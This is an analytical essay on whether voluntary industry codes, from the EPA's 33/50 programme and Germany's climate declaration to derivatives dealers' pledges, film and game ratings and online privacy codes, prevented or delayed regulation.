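If participants had cut their releases after 1990 only as fast as non-participants did, they would have released about 477 million pounds in 1995 instead of 338 million. The difference of 139 million is 17% of the total fall since 1988. But participants had already cut their releases faster before the programme began, by 20% between 1988 and 1990 against 7% for the others. If they had kept up their earlier pace, they would have released about 420 million pounds in 1995, and the programme would account for only 10% of the fall.

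So perhaps five-sixths or more of the celebrated reduction would have happened anyway. The programme still looks useful on these figures, since participants ended up 20–29% below where they would otherwise have been. Both estimates could be too low if the publicity led non-participants to clean up too, or too high if the companies that joined were those with the easiest cuts still to make. Statisticians who have tried to correct for these problems disagree. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) list studies that found voluntary programmes of this kind quite effective and others that found them ineffective or even harmful.

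An international treaty, the Montreal Protocol, was forcing companies to stop using some of the 17 chemicals because they damage the ozone layer. The treaty does not explain the whole decline, because the EPA calculated that releases of the other chemicals also fell by 50% between 1988 and 1995.

The EPA set up 33/50 to find out whether voluntary programmes could bring reductions sooner than regulation alone. It did not offer the programme as a replacement for any particular law, and Congress had already ordered standards for many of the same chemicals in 1990. Under the related Early Reductions Program, however, a plant that cut its air emissions before the EPA proposed a standard got six extra years to comply with it. By September 1994 the agency was processing only 40 applications. Industry representatives told the GAO that companies had too little time to comply, given the costs and the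 complicated requirements.

### Germany's climate declaration

The German case is closer to a straightforward exchange. By late 1994 the government was preparing to host a United Nations climate conference in Berlin, and it threatened industry with an ordinance on the use of waste heat and a tax on carbon and energy. In March 1995, weeks before the conference, industry federations declared that they would cut their specific CO2 emissions (emissions per unit of output) by "up to 20%" from 1987 levels by 2005. A growing industry could meet this target while its total emissions rose. The government agreed not to introduce the ordinance.

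According to the European Environment Agency's *Declaration by German Industry and Trade on Global Warming Prevention*, the federations set their own targets, often choosing ones they could easily meet. The declaration included no monitoring or penalties. After heavy criticism, the federations revised it in 1996. They dropped the words "up to", moved the base year to 1990 and brought in an economic research institute to verify progress. Twelve federations also added targets for their total emissions.

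Even the improved version seems to have required little. Kübler (1998), in *German Industry's Declaration on Climate Protection*, found that by 1994 and 1995 industry had already achieved most of what it promised for 2005. This was partly because companies closed or modernised inefficient plants in the east after German reunification. Fuel use at eastern cement works fell from 4,250 kilojoules per kilogram of product in 1987 to 3,180 in 1995, while in the west it fell only from 3,130 to 2,950.

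Cement was also the one industry with enough earlier data for a proper test. *Assessing Voluntary Commitments* (Böhringer and Frondel, 2002) fitted a straight line to the industry's fuel use from 1974 to 1995, before the declaration could have had any effect, and extended it to 2005. The line reaches about 2,780 kilojoules per kilogram, and the industry had promised 2,800, so it had promised only to roughly continue its existing trend. A straight-line forecast is crude, and fuel prices or a lack of cheap improvements could have slowed progress, in which case the promise would have been worth something. But the burden of proof surely lies with an industry whose target matches its own trend.

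The energy tax came in 1999, after the Social Democrats and Greens took power. They had won the 1998 election on a promise to shift taxes from labour to energy. From April 1999 electricity was taxed at 2 pfennigs per kilowatt-hour, and taxes on petrol, heating oil and gas went up. But according to Mehling's *Germany's Ecological Tax Reform*, manufacturers paid only a fifth of the electricity rate once their yearly tax bill passed 1,000 deutschmarks. They could also claim a refund if the tax cost them much more than they saved through lower pension contributions. The government had wanted to exempt energy-intensive industries altogether, but dropped the idea under pressure from the European Commission.

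Some federations had hesitated in 1995 because they feared ending up with both an agreement and a tax. They did end up with both, although the tax fell mostly on others. The ZEW's *The Resumption of the Ecological Tax Reform* concluded that the tax relief for manufacturers considerably weakened their incentive to save energy.

It is unclear how much of this relief resulted from the declaration. Mehling attributes it to massive protests by interest groups and to worries about competitiveness, which would have existed without any declaration. The relief and the declaration became linked later, in 2000, when industry raised its target to a 28% cut by 2005 and the government promised in return to postpone regulation and to take industry's contribution into account in the energy tax, according to the IEA's *Agreement with Industry on CO2 Emissions Cuts* (2017).

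It is just as hard to say what delayed the tax. European governments had been arguing about a carbon tax for years before 1995, and the coalition then in power in Germany might never have passed one. Böhringer and Rutherford write that voluntary agreements led several OECD countries to suspend plans for CO2 taxes. In Germany, though, the 1998 election probably affected the timing more than the declaration did.

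The waste heat ordinance is a better example of a law that an agreement replaced. It had no popular campaign behind it and would have raised no revenue, and the new government did not revive it. Germany first imposed a broad duty on companies to avoid and reuse waste heat in its Energy Efficiency Act of 2023. Heavy industry came under binding climate rules sooner. In 2005, the year the declaration's targets fell due, the EU's emissions trading system put a legal cap on the emissions of power stations and large factories.

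### The carmakers' 140 grams

In the mid-1990s, the average new car sold in the EU emitted about 186 grams of CO2 per kilometre in official tests, and European governments wanted to cut that to 120. In 1998 the European carmakers' association, ACEA, promised to bring the average down to 140 grams by 2008. Japanese and Korean manufacturers made the same promise for 2009. The European Commission accepted and said it would propose a law if the manufacturers missed the target or made too little progress.

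This agreement was much better designed than the German declaration. It set a single target, a cut of about 25%, and governments collected the data. It also set an interim range of 165–170 grams for 2003, which the European manufacturers met. The industry group BusinessEurope (2002) cited it as a case where an EU-wide agreement made sense, because the commitment affected product standards across the single market.

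Progress then slowed as buyers chose larger and more powerful cars. The average in 2008 was about 154 grams, so carmakers had achieved 32 grams of the 46-gram cut they had promised. Some of that reduction came from a shift to diesel engines, which some governments encouraged through lower fuel taxes.

In February 2007, before the deadline, the Commission announced that the voluntary approach had not done enough and that it would propose a law. The EU adopted the regulation in April 2009. It set an average of 130 grams of CO2 per kilometre, phased in between 2012 and 2015, with a target of 95 grams to follow. A manufacturer that exceeded its own limit had to pay a penalty for every excess gram on every car it sold.

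Under the agreement, average emissions fell by about 2.5 grams a year. Between 2008 and 2015 they fell by nearly 5 grams a year, to about 120 grams. The law was only partly responsible, because fuel prices and national car taxes also changed. The official test had also become less reliable, as manufacturers learned to get low laboratory results from cars that emitted far more on the road. Still, the agreement probably delayed the law by several years, and the law then set a weaker target for 2015 than governments had originally wanted to meet by 2005 or, at the latest, 2010.

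### Why the laws came anyway

Reviews of many programmes suggest that these four are not unusually weak. The OECD's 2003 survey of voluntary approaches described their environmental effectiveness as "often questionable". *Reality Check*, a 2007 collection of evaluations from the United States, Europe and Japan edited by Richard Morgenstern and William Pizer, was slightly more favourable. The programmes seemed to bring some improvement, but none of the evaluations found convincing evidence of a dramatic one.

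| Agreement | Threat when firms made the promise | Could outsiders tell whether firms kept it? | What happened to the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, 1989 | Public anger, and a clean air bill already before Congress | Hardly; no target levels, and outside certification only from 2005 | Passed in 1990 |
| 33/50, 1991 | Standards that Congress had already ordered | Yes, from public emissions reports | Went ahead, with extra time for some early movers |
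| German declaration, 1995 | A waste heat ordinance and an energy tax | Partly; independent verification from 1996, but targets close to existing trends | Ordinance shelved; tax passed in 1999 with manufacturers largely spared |
| Carmakers, 1998 | A law if the target was missed | Yes, from official test data | Passed in 2009, binding from 2012 |

People who study voluntary programmes usually recommend a credible threat, measurable targets and outside checks. The carmakers' agreement had all three, and it led to a law more clearly than the others did. This makes sense because people can see when firms miss a clear target. When the average stood at around 160 grams in 2007, nobody could argue that the industry was about to reach 140. A company can hardly fail Responsible Care in the same way, and the German federations had chosen targets they were nearly certain to meet.

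So the features that make a code good for the public may also make it less likely to hold off a law for long, unless firms keep their promises. An industry that mainly wants to avoid a law does better with a target it would reach anyway. Böhringer and Frondel argue that outsiders often cannot tell such a target from a demanding one, because data from before the promise are missing. They think monitoring is not enough, and that a government should negotiate the targets itself and set them for each firm.

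Outside checks seem to matter most if someone can act on the results. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear plants inspect one another. The institute has twice shown its findings to the federal regulator, which in one case ordered a plant to shut down. Plants therefore have good reason to listen to the institute's inspectors. But nuclear power was already strictly regulated, so the institute's code works alongside the law rather than replacing it.

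Whether a government carries out a threat to legislate also depends on who is in office. The German government said it would not hesitate to regulate if industry delivered little more than business as usual. Several researchers concluded that this was all industry had delivered, yet the government accepted a revised declaration. Parties that had never been part of the bargain introduced the tax. An industry can therefore lose a code's protection after an election even if it kept its promises, and a weak code can last for years under a government that would rather not legislate.

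### An imperfect agreement now or a better law later

Defenders of these agreements reply that it is unfair to compare them with an ideal law passed on the same day. If a law is years away, even modest restraint in the meantime is a gain. German officials told the European Environment Agency that an agreement was faster than legislation, and the energy tax was hard to pass. Its first stage got through the lower house by 332 votes to 299, after protests so strong that many observers expected the whole reform to fail.

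Whether this is right depends on how much the agreement achieves and how long it delays the law. Suppose a law would bring benefits of 100 a year but could not start for five years, while an agreement could bring 30 a year starting now. If the law still arrives on time, the agreement adds 150. Each year of delay to the law subtracts 70, the difference between their annual benefits, so the agreement is beneficial overall if the delay is no more than about two years. If the agreement brings only 5 a year, it adds 25 and each year of delay subtracts 95, so a delay of little more than three months makes it harmful overall.

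By this standard, 33/50 was probably worthwhile, since it seems to have achieved something and did not generally delay the Clean Air Act's standards. The cement makers' promise was worth so little that almost any delay to a law would have outweighed it. The carmakers' agreement is the hardest to judge. It brought real reductions, but nobody knows how many would have happened anyway or whether the EU could have agreed on a law in 1998. If a law had been possible by about 2003, Europe lost several years of faster progress. But if car-producing countries would have blocked any law until the voluntary approach had visibly failed, the agreement may have been the quickest way to get one.

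## Did self-policing keep derivatives unregulated before 2008?

Six investment banks promised in March 1995 to report their largest derivatives deals, hoping to keep Congress from regulating the business. Congress didn't regulate it for the next five years, then passed a law in December 2000 that kept regulators out of most of it. In September 2008 the insurer AIG nearly collapsed because of its derivatives, and self-regulation got much of the blame.

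An over-the-counter (OTC) derivative is a contract that two parties negotiate privately instead of trading on an exchange. For example, a company that has borrowed at a variable interest rate and fears that rates will rise can agree to pay a dealer a fixed rate and receive the variable rate in return. This contract is called a swap. If the dealer fails, the company loses its protection. When a contract is traded on an exchange, the exchange's clearinghouse takes on the risk of default, as *Testimony of Brooksley Born* (Born, 1998) explained to the Senate. Dealers also trade heavily with one another, so losses can spread. When one fails, the others lose what it owed them and have to replace their contracts with it, probably at a bad price because everyone else is doing the same.

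### A warning and a promise

In 1993 the Group of Thirty, a private body of central bankers, financiers and academics, published recommendations on managing the risks of derivatives. Commercial banks had supervisors who could press them to follow such advice, but the big investment banks had no such supervisor because they dealt in derivatives through affiliates that the SEC had no power to regulate.

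A bill on derivatives reached the House in January 1994. In April, eight securities firms offered to report their risks to the SEC voluntarily. In a letter from the Securities Industry Association (1994), they argued that a voluntary structure would be "more efficient and productive" than other kinds of supervision. They acknowledged that regulators worried about dealers with too little capital (the owners' money that absorbs losses) and about defaults spreading from one dealer to another, but said dealers had so far avoided any serious incident.

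*Financial Derivatives*, a 1994 report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), warned that 15 closely linked dealers handled most of the American derivatives business. If one of them failed or suddenly stopped trading, markets would suffer and the government would probably have to step in. GAO urged Congress to bring the unregulated affiliates of securities firms and insurers under a federal regulator. Legislators introduced six derivatives bills that year and passed none. One of them, H.R. 4503, would have required regulators to set consistent standards for capital, disclosure and examinations, according to GAO.

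Orange County, California, filed for bankruptcy in December 1994 after losing about $1.7 billion on risky investments. The British bank Barings failed in February 1995 after one employee lost over $1 billion on futures and options. Less than two weeks later, the six investment banks, calling themselves the Derivatives Policy Group, published their framework.

Five of the six agreed to send quarterly reports to the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures. (The sixth, CS First Boston, had a derivatives affiliate that already reported to the Bank of England.) The reports listed each firm's 20 largest exposures to customers and other dealers, and gave figures on revenue and credit quality. According to GAO's follow-up report, *Financial Derivatives* (1996), through August 1996 the regulators had received everything the firms had agreed to send. So the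 firms kept this promise, unlike the carmakers who missed their emissions target.

But the firms had promised little. They estimated how much they might lose in the worst week out of a hundred, but rejected a formula that would have used these estimates to set minimum capital levels. Outside auditors reviewed the models behind the estimates and gave no opinion on them, because there was no accepted standard for judging them. Neither regulator could inspect the affiliates or order them to change anything. A CFTC official told GAO that the lists might be of little use in a crisis because they left out customers' names.

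The framework also covered less of the market than it seemed to. The Los Angeles Times put the six firms' share at more than 90%, a figure that can hardly have included commercial banks. Among the 15 largest American dealers in 1995, seven banks held 67% of the contracts by notional amount (the sum used to calculate payments), and five of the six firms held 29%. AIG and two other insurance groups held the other 4%. These three groups had not joined the framework, and their dealing affiliates faced no capital rules or examinations.

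### Why dealers were supposed to police one another

Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, told Congress in July 1998 that deals negotiated privately between professionals did not need regulation. A dealer that trades with a weak firm risks its own money, so it has good reason to investigate the firm, limit its exposure and demand collateral. Others should then trade with reckless firms only on bad terms, or not at all. The securities firms had made a similar point in 1994, writing that their business depended on credit ratings and on the market's opinion of their management.

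Direct regulation might even weaken this discipline. Breeden (1994), who had chaired the SEC until the previous year, warned that it might suggest the government stood behind a dealer's debts. The dealer's trading partners would then have less reason to check whether the dealer could pay.

Each party sees only its own contracts, so it can overestimate another firm's ability to pay. Suppose a firm with $10 billion in capital sells ten banks protection against a fall in the value of certain bonds, covering $5 billion of bonds for each bank. If the bonds lose 40% of their value, the firm owes each bank $2 billion, or $20 billion in total, which is twice its capital. But a bank that knows only about its own contract will think the firm has five times what it owes.

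A regulator who could see all ten contracts might spot the danger. The 1995 reports were a small step toward that, because a recurring customer code would reveal a concentration of risk and regulators could then ask for the customer's name. Bank supervisors, who oversaw most of the market, rejected GAO's advice to collect such information regularly. They said they could already get it through ongoing monitoring, and that it changed too often for periodic collection to be useful.

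A self-interested dealer also has no reason to consider the damage its failure would do to firms it has never traded with. It may reasonably hold enough capital to protect its shareholders in most years, but too little to protect the financial system.

### A fight over 75 questions

Brooksley Born became chair of the CFTC in 1996. In May 1998 the commission published *Over-the-Counter Derivatives*, a "concept release" with 75 questions about whether its rules still suited the market. The commission asked, for example, whether dealers should have to register, hold minimum capital or disclose risks to their customers. It also asked whether self-regulation could make government rules unnecessary, and cited the work of the Derivatives Policy Group and the Group of Thirty. The release left all existing exemptions in force, and the commission said any new restrictions would apply only to future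 deals. One of the four commissioners dissented, arguing that the release explored kinds of regulation that might not suit an OTC market.

The same day, Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin, Greenspan and SEC chairman Arthur Levitt announced "grave concerns" about the release. Notes of a meeting the month before, which appear in the Project On Government Oversight's *How the Clinton Team Thwarted Effort to Regulate Derivatives*, suggest why. Rubin said the financial community was "petrified", and Greenspan worried that the business would move to London. An unknown author wrote the notes by hand, so they may not record anyone's exact words.

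Their main public objection concerned legal certainty. The Commodity Exchange Act generally required futures to trade on regulated exchanges. If a court ruled that a swap was a future, the swap might be illegal, and the side that had lost money on it could refuse to pay. The CFTC had exempted most swaps in 1993, but it had no power to exempt futures on individual stocks. Any hint that swaps might be futures therefore worried banks that dealt in swaps tied to stocks.

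Rivalry between the SEC and the CFTC made matters worse. In December 1997 the SEC had proposed its own lighter rules for derivatives dealers, and the CFTC had objected that they might conflict with the commodities law. The SEC then testified against the CFTC's concept release, arguing that ordinary swaps were not futures and expressing doubt that the CFTC had authority over them.

The Treasury proposed a law to stop the CFTC from making new rules on swaps while a group of regulators studied the subject. Born told the Senate that her questions had created no emergency, and that the proposal would prevent the commission from acting in a real one. Some in the White House also had doubts. Sarah Rosen, an economic adviser, wrote in an email, "Without better justification, sounds like Treasury wants to protect the traders from regulation." She added that, by the Treasury's argument, nobody could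 ever discuss regulating any market.

### From a near-collapse to deregulation

In September 1998, the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) nearly failed. It had borrowed heavily to bet on derivatives and other investments. The Federal Reserve organised a rescue in which the fund's creditors and trading partners put in $3.6 billion. All six firms behind the 1995 framework, or their successors, contributed.

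LTCM showed that sophisticated firms could fail to monitor one another. They had lent to the fund and traded with it without grasping the size of its positions. The 1995 reports were poorly suited to revealing such positions because they ranked exposures after subtracting collateral, so a customer that had posted enough collateral to cover its current losses could stay off the list however large its bets were.

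Congress nevertheless barred the CFTC from making new rules on swaps until March 1999. The dealers responded to LTCM with another voluntary effort in June 1999, when twelve commercial and investment banks published guidelines for dealing with heavily indebted customers, including hedge funds. E. Gerald Corrigan of Goldman Sachs, who had led the 1995 group, co-chaired the effort. In April, a group of regulators had recommended that hedge funds publicly disclose information about their trading. The banks preferred to give such information only to regulators, and only on request, according to American Banker's *Industry Panel Proposes Mild, Voluntary Rules On Hedge Fund Risks*.

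In November 1999 the same group of regulators recommended excluding most financial swaps between sophisticated parties from the Commodity Exchange Act. The group included Greenspan, Levitt, the new Treasury secretary Lawrence Summers and Born's successor at the CFTC. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets' *Over-the-Counter Derivatives Markets and the Commodity Exchange Act* (1999) described "private counterparty discipline" as the main safeguard against a failure spreading through the financial system. It said dealers had generally managed credit risk effectively, which was a generous judgement only 14 months after LTCM nearly collapsed.

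The regulators wanted more information about the affiliates of securities firms, but they proposed no law for dealers with no link to a bank or broker, such as those owned by insurers. They reasoned that these dealers had a small share of the market and that private discipline seemed to be restraining them.

Congress largely followed this advice in the Commodity Futures Modernization Act of December 2000. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000*, the futures exchanges had also wanted changes, complaining that regulation put them at a disadvantage against the OTC market. The act also preempted state gambling laws, so states could not apply them to the swaps it excluded.

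### What went wrong in 2008

When the act passed, the notional amount of OTC derivatives worldwide was $95.2 trillion. By June 2008 it had grown sevenfold, to $672.6 trillion. These totals greatly overstate the money at risk. In 1995, for example, replacing every outstanding OTC contract would have cost less than 5% of the notional amount. Most of the contracts in 2008 were interest rate swaps, which contributed little to the financial crisis.

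Much of the trouble came from credit default swaps, in which the seller receives regular fees and promises to pay if a bond or loan defaults. AIG had used derivatives to take on $79 billion of exposure to mortgage-related products. It had an excellent credit rating, so buyers generally asked for no collateral at the start. When the mortgage products lost value and rating agencies downgraded AIG, buyers demanded cash that it did not have. On 16 September 2008 the Federal Reserve agreed to lend AIG up to $85 billion, and the government's total commitment later reached about $182 billion.

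Some of AIG's trading partners had been monitoring it. Goldman Sachs began demanding collateral in the summer of 2007 and bought protection against AIG's failure. Both steps were prudent for Goldman, but such collateral demands drained AIG's cash and brought its collapse closer. The rescue then paid the buyers of AIG's mortgage swaps in full, so even careless buyers lost nothing on them.

By then, the federal Office of Thrift Supervision was responsible for overseeing the whole AIG group because AIG owned a savings bank, but the agency failed to restrain the swaps business. A law that only gave AIG's derivatives dealer a federal supervisor might therefore have achieved little. A law that required capital or collateral from the start would have had a better chance of limiting those sales, because it would have made selling so much protection expensive.

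### The SEC's voluntary supervision

From 2004, the SEC ran its own voluntary programme, in which five investment banks let it supervise their whole groups, including the parts it had no legal power to regulate. In return, they could use their own risk models to calculate how much capital their brokerage arms needed. European rules gave them another reason to join, since groups without an equivalent supervisor at home faced closer oversight in Europe.

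Within six months in 2008, all five stopped being independent investment banks. JPMorgan Chase bought Bear Stearns in a rescue backed by the Federal Reserve, Lehman Brothers went bankrupt, and Merrill Lynch agreed to sell itself to Bank of America. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley became bank holding companies under the Federal Reserve's supervision.

SEC chairman Christopher Cox ended the CSE programme on 26 September 2008. In *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program*, Cox (2008) wrote that the crisis had made it "abundantly clear that voluntary regulation does not work". He argued that firms took the programme less seriously because they could leave whenever they liked.

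Christopher Cox had some incentive to blame the programme's design, because he was responding to reports by the SEC's inspector general that criticised how the agency ran it. The SEC had known about many of Bear Stearns's risks and done too little about them. The programme was also closer to the government-run schemes described earlier than to an industry code, since the SEC set the terms. Its failure shows how weak supervision can be when firms may leave, but we learn less from it about rules that firms write for themselves.

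### Did deregulation cause the crisis?

Congress set up the ten-member Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission to investigate the crisis. In January 2011 its six-member majority concluded that OTC derivatives had contributed significantly to the crisis, and called the 2000 act a key turning point. The majority said that credit default swaps encouraged investors to buy risky mortgage securities, other derivatives multiplied the bets on the same mortgages, and AIG's near-failure spread fear through the financial system. Born was one of the six, so she was partly endorsing her earlier position. Born (2013) cited the commission's report for the view that decades of deregulation, and the failure to regulate new markets, had made the financial system extremely fragile.

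Three of the four dissenters, in a joint statement (Hennessey 2011, *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Keith Hennessey, Commissioner*), distinguished their approach from single-cause explanations, such as unregulated derivatives or housing policy. They stressed that countries with quite different rules had also had housing bubbles and failing banks. The fourth, Peter Wallison, blamed American housing policy. He argued that AIG was the only company known to have failed because of credit default swaps, and that it was an outlier.

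The dissenters are probably right that regulating derivatives would not have prevented the crisis, since households would still have defaulted on their mortgages and banks would still have held mortgage securities. But the majority has a good case that the lack of regulation made the crisis worse. AIG's position alone was large enough to force a rescue, and GAO had warned in 1994 about the failure of a single company. In *Governmental Regulation and Self-Regulation*, Volden and Wiseman (2012) similarly report a consensus that self-regulation could not manage complex mortgage products, but doubt one can fairly say that active government would have prevented the crisis.

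### From pledges to legal duties

The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 ended the exclusion of most swaps from regulation. Earlier that month Gary Gensler, by then chairman of the CFTC, had told the inquiry commission that the bill would bring comprehensive regulation to the OTC market for the first time (Gensler 2010, *Testimony of Chairman Gary Gensler Before the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission*).

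| | The 1995 framework | The Dodd-Frank Act |
|---|---|---|
| Firms covered | Six investment banks | Swap dealers and other major participants |
| Capital | Estimates of possible losses, with no minimum | Required minimums, plus collateral for many swaps outside clearinghouses |
| Reporting | The 20 largest exposures each quarter, without names | Every swap, to a data repository |
| If one party fails | The other bears the loss | A clearinghouse absorbs it, for most standardised swaps |
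| Enforcement | None | Federal regulators |

For about five years, supervisors had pressed dealers to make pledges on matters such as central clearing and standard contracts. FX Markets' *Future of OTC operational commitments under review* reports that supervisors began to reconsider these pledges as binding rules approached. The pledges probably made mandatory clearing easier to introduce, because dealers had already built some of the systems it needed. But Congress acted because of the crisis.

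### How much did the codes matter?

If the 1995 framework helped prevent a law, the checklist for single cases points to its influence on the SEC as the most likely way, since the bills would have gained a powerful supporter if Levitt had asked for a law. But Levitt said he would not have known what to ask for, so he might not have asked even without the framework. The 1994 bills died before the framework existed, but after the securities firms had offered to create one. Republicans, who generally wanted less regulation, took control of Congress in January 1995, and the four bills introduced by mid-1996 did not get past committee.

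AIG, Prudential and General Re provide a rough test of whether the framework held Congress back, because these insurers had no code. If it did, Congress had less reason to spare them. GAO pointed out the gap in 1994 and 1996, but Congress left it open. The insurers' small market share may partly explain this inaction, but it still suggests that Congress had little interest in regulating derivatives dealers, with or without a code.

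By 1998 the framework seems to have mattered even less. The published remarks from the April meeting are about fear in the markets, the CFTC's authority and competition from London, and none mentions the framework.

Legal certainty was a real concern, but it explains only part of the 2000 act. The Working Group recommended a clause to stop a party from escaping its obligations just because a contract broke the terms of an exemption. Congress could have used such a clause to protect existing swaps and still let the CFTC regulate new ones. Rivalry explains why the SEC opposed the CFTC, but not why Congress gave no other agency the job. In a memo to a White House colleague, *PWGFM Report on OTC Derivatives*, Williams (1999) noted that the regulators had left open who would regulate the market if the need arose.

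Lobbying and free-market conviction explain most of what self-policing does not. Rubin later told the inquiry commission that he had not opposed regulating derivatives, but that the industry's opposition had been insurmountable. That account is self-serving, since he had led the fight against Born, but it fits what he said about a "petrified" industry at the time. Born thought that some of her opponents rejected regulation on principle and that others wanted to keep the big banks happy. Conviction best explains the decision to leave the insurers' dealers unregulated, since the regulators relied on private discipline there without even a voluntary code to support it.

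The codes probably made that conviction more respectable. In a February 1999 letter to its bank supervisors, the Federal Reserve listed the Group of Thirty's study and the 1995 framework among its sources on sound practice. But officials who believed that dealers would watch one another out of self-interest did not need a signed promise from them. Congress would probably have passed much the same law in 2000 even if the six firms had never made their promise.

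## What did codes for films, video games and the internet lead to?

Films, video games and websites have a protection that derivatives lacked, because courts may strike down laws that restrict speech. Codes in these industries have had very different results. In the United States, age ratings for films and games have taken the place of a law for decades. Most early American codes on online privacy collapsed, and Congress passed no general privacy law. In the EU, a code on disinformation was built into the framework of a binding law.

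### Ratings for films and games

For much of the twentieth century, American states and cities could censor films before anyone saw them. The Supreme Court allowed this in 1915, but ruled in 1952 that films were protected speech. Two decisions in April 1968 suggested that laws protecting only children might survive. The court upheld a New York law against selling under-17s sexual material that adults could legally buy. It struck down a Dallas ordinance on films unsuitable for children, but only because the criteria were too vague, so a city with clearer criteria could perhaps have set its own age limits. That November the studios introduced national age ratings, and cinema owners agreed to enforce them.

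In December 1993, Senators Joseph Lieberman and Herb Kohl held hearings on violent video games such as *Mortal Kombat*. Early in 1994, Lieberman introduced a bill to create a federal commission that would press the industry to rate its games and could step in if the industry's own system was inadequate. The industry set up the Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB) that year, and the bill went no further. The public probably lost little, because the board supplied the labels the bill was meant to produce.

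After the Columbine school shooting of 1999, the FTC began to check how well shops and cinemas enforced the ratings. It sent 13- to 16-year-olds to buy restricted products without a parent. In the first survey, in 2000, they could buy games rated M (for ages 17 and up) 84% of the time, according to the Entertainment Merchants Association's *FTC Survey*. The figure fell to 69% in 2003 and later to 42%, and it was 13% in both 2010 and 2012.

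Part of this fall may come from a change in the shops surveyed. The 2012 survey covered only chains, whereas the overall figure of 42% combined national sellers, which sold M-rated games 35% of the time, with smaller sellers, which did so 63% of the time. But a drop from 35% to 13% would still be large.

The film and music industries did worse than the games industry. In 2012 the FTC's young buyers got into R-rated films in 24% of attempts, and bought R-rated DVDs in 30% and CDs with a warning label in 47%. Target refused all 37 attempts to buy an M-rated game but sold R-rated DVDs in 51% of attempts, so differences in care between shops can't fully explain the gap. The ESRB attributes the games industry's better results to its work with a council of retailers and its own undercover audits twice a year. It has an interest in saying so, but the Target figures fit its explanation. The makers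 of the main consoles also refuse to carry unrated games, so a publisher that ignores the code loses much of its market.

It is hard to tell how many laws these codes prevented, because courts would have struck many of them down anyway. In the 2000s several states banned the sale of violent games to minors. Judges blocked these laws, and in 2011 the Supreme Court ruled against California's, holding that violent games are protected speech. Such laws would probably have failed even without the ESRB.

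The ratings did influence the California decision. A state that restricts protected speech must show a compelling need, and the court thought the rating system already did much to stop children from buying violent games on their own, citing the FTC's undercover surveys. Good compliance with a code can therefore help defeat a law already passed, although this one would probably have failed even without the ratings.

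The American constitution also makes it hard to turn ratings into law. In 1970 federal courts stopped Pennsylvania and the city of Kenosha, Wisconsin, from giving the film ratings legal force. Germany and Britain have weaker limits on speech laws. Germany's games industry also set up a rating body in 1994, and a law made its ratings binding in 2003, after a school shooting in Erfurt. Britain gave legal force to a European industry scheme for games in 2012. Two countries are limited evidence, but they suggest that American ratings stayed voluntary partly because legislators could not easily write them into law.

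### American online privacy

In 1998 the FTC surveyed more than 1,400 websites to see whether voluntary efforts were protecting people's data. It looked for four practices: telling people what a site collects (notice), letting them refuse further uses (choice), letting them see and correct their data (access), and keeping the data safe (security). In the main sample, 92% of sites collected personal information, but only 14% disclosed anything about what they did with it. The commission asked Congress to protect children, and according to FTC testimony, Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act four months later.

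For adults, the commission recommended waiting because the industry had begun some promising efforts. A 1999 survey by Mary Culnan of Georgetown University found that only 10% of sites had disclosures that even touched on all four practices, but a majority of the commissioners still wanted to give the industry more time.

They changed their minds in May 2000. The FTC's *Privacy Online* (2000) reported a new survey of busy American websites:

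| | Random sample of busy sites | The most popular sites |
|---|---|---|
| Posted at least one privacy disclosure | 88% | 100% |
| Met basic standards for notice and choice | 41% | 60% |
| Followed all four practices, at least in part | 20% | 42% |
| Displayed the seal of a self-regulatory programme | 8% | 45% |

Nearly every site now posted something about privacy, but most still offered less than the commission wanted. The FTC could punish a site that broke its own privacy policy but generally could not make a site adopt one. The commissioners voted three to two to ask Congress for a law covering all consumer websites. Orson Swindle, who voted against, called the report "embarrassingly flawed" in his *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Orson Swindle*.

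The advertising networks produced their code that July. These companies place ads on many unrelated websites and can follow a visitor from one to the next, usually without the visitor noticing. Their group, the Network Advertising Initiative (NAI), later featured in the Google cookie case. It promised that people would be told about the tracking and could opt out. It also promised that members would not build profiles from sensitive medical or financial data about identifiable people, and would accept independent checks.

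The FTC's *Online Profiling* (2000) praised this as a "solid self-regulatory scheme" whose members made up over 90% of the industry by revenue. It still asked for "backstop legislation", because only a law could bind the other 10%, new companies and any members that dropped out. Swindle objected that the commission's majority could not identify the other 10%. He also feared that industries would stop writing codes if the commission recommended a law regardless, which is a reasonable worry because a code would then no longer help them avoid one.

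But the law never passed. In October 2001 Timothy Muris, the FTC's new chairman under President George W. Bush, said it was "too soon" to conclude that workable legislation was possible, according to the FTC. He promised 50% more resources for privacy, stronger enforcement of existing law and a national do-not-call list.

Most of the voluntary programmes then declined. *The Network Advertising Initiative* (Dixon, 2007) found that by 2002 the NAI had two members left of the nine companies that had signed its founding document. People opted out by storing a cookie, a small file in the browser, so anyone who deleted their cookies to protect their privacy could delete the opt-out too. TRUSTe, the seal company that handled complaints, at first published separate figures for the NAI but had stopped by 2007.

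*Many Failures* (Gellman and Dixon, 2011) describes similar declines elsewhere. A group of companies that sold information about individuals broke up in 2001. The group said a new law had made its code unnecessary, but the law did not cover those companies. The Privacy Leadership Initiative lasted about two years. BBBOnline's programme was more substantial, with monitoring and a way to resolve disputes, but it stopped taking applications in 2007.

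The World Privacy Forum, the source of these accounts, is an advocacy group that wants stronger protection. It also says little about the dot-com crash, during which several of the NAI's founders closed or merged. But the crash can't easily explain why the NAI left its standards unchanged until 2008, years after online advertising had recovered. The NAI revised them when the FTC became interested in tracking again, and its membership grew again. FTC commissioner Jon Leibowitz warned soon afterwards that this could be the industry's "last clear chance" to show that self-regulation worked, according to CDT's *Neither a Retreat Nor an Imprimatur*.

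The programmes' decline once the threat faded in 2001 fits Glachant's model better than that of Maxwell and colleagues.

The codes delayed the FTC's request for a law but explain less of what happened later. In 1998 and 1999 the commission gave industry efforts as its reason for waiting. By May 2000 it had decided that the codes were inadequate, and when Muris backed away from legislation, he cited the difficulty of writing a workable law and the poor experience with banks' privacy notices. The codes did not prevent the children's law, but protecting children is popular, and that law imposed no requirements on most websites.

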